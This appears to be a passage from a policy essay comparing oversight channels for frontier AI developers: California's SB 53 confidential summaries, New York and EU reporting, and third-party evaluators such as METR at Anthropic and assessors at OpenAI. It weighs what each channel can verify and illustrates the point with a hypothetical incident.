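Private evaluators have the most thorough access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced such access for six METR staff on 15 October. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and they have company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

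In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can compare what a company writes with what its systems record, which nobody at Cal OES can do. But they are there at the company's invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

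Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. They have similar access, but Anthropic can remove its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. Despite its closeness to the company, METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports more than once. Its lack of authority is the more serious problem. If METR found that a model was too dangerous to use, it could tell Anthropic and perhaps the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do.

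| Channel | Who sees what | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES sees a confidential summary | Only with the company's cooperation, an employee's disclosure or an investigation |
| New York | A state office sees a similar summary and a register of developers | It can notice a missing summary but has no independent way to verify one |
| European Union | The AI Office sees detailed reports on marketed models; its view of purely internal models is disputed | Yes, for models that the AI Act covers |
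| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators see internal systems; the public sees redacted findings | Yes, while Anthropic allows it |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each sees what its agreement covers; the public sees redacted findings | Yes, within the agreed scope |

A company could combine two of these channels by attaching an evaluator's unredacted findings to its California summary. SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in their transparency reports, but not in the summaries.

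### The best case for California's channel

The summaries have an advantage over voluntary measures because a company can't decide to stop sending them. Anthropic could end METR's access or rewrite its own policy on risk reports, but it could not exempt itself from SB 53. The duty also covers large developers that have never let in an outside evaluator, and the state knows least about those companies.

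A summary can also arrive before anything has gone wrong. If a company truthfully reported that a model had become much better at hacking, officials would have time to ask how the company was containing it and to consider what the state would do if containment failed. They would not need to verify every figure first, just as fire services investigate alarms without proof of a fire. A company is unlikely to exaggerate a serious risk when reporting on itself, so false reassurance is a greater danger to the state than a false alarm.

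Even an unverified summary is a useful record of what the company said and when. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures let others judge a developer's later claims and conduct against its earlier statements. They also cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. This may apply to the summaries, since a company can't rule out an audit even though nobody has promised one.

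Suppose Heron 4 causes a serious accident in September. Investigators could compare Quillmere's March summary with its internal records. If the records showed that most employees could reach the version without safeguards, Quillmere would have to explain why it had told the state that only 22 could. The comparison might also clear the company by showing that it had warned the state about the weakness that led to the accident. If Quillmere had sent the short summary instead, investigators would have only its statement that the risk was "acceptable", which is much harder to disprove.

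The comparison is possible only if the internal records still exist. A company that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the redacted information for five years, but the act doesn't require it to keep the assessments behind its confidential summaries. Cal OES could ask companies to keep them, and a careful company would do so anyway to defend itself.
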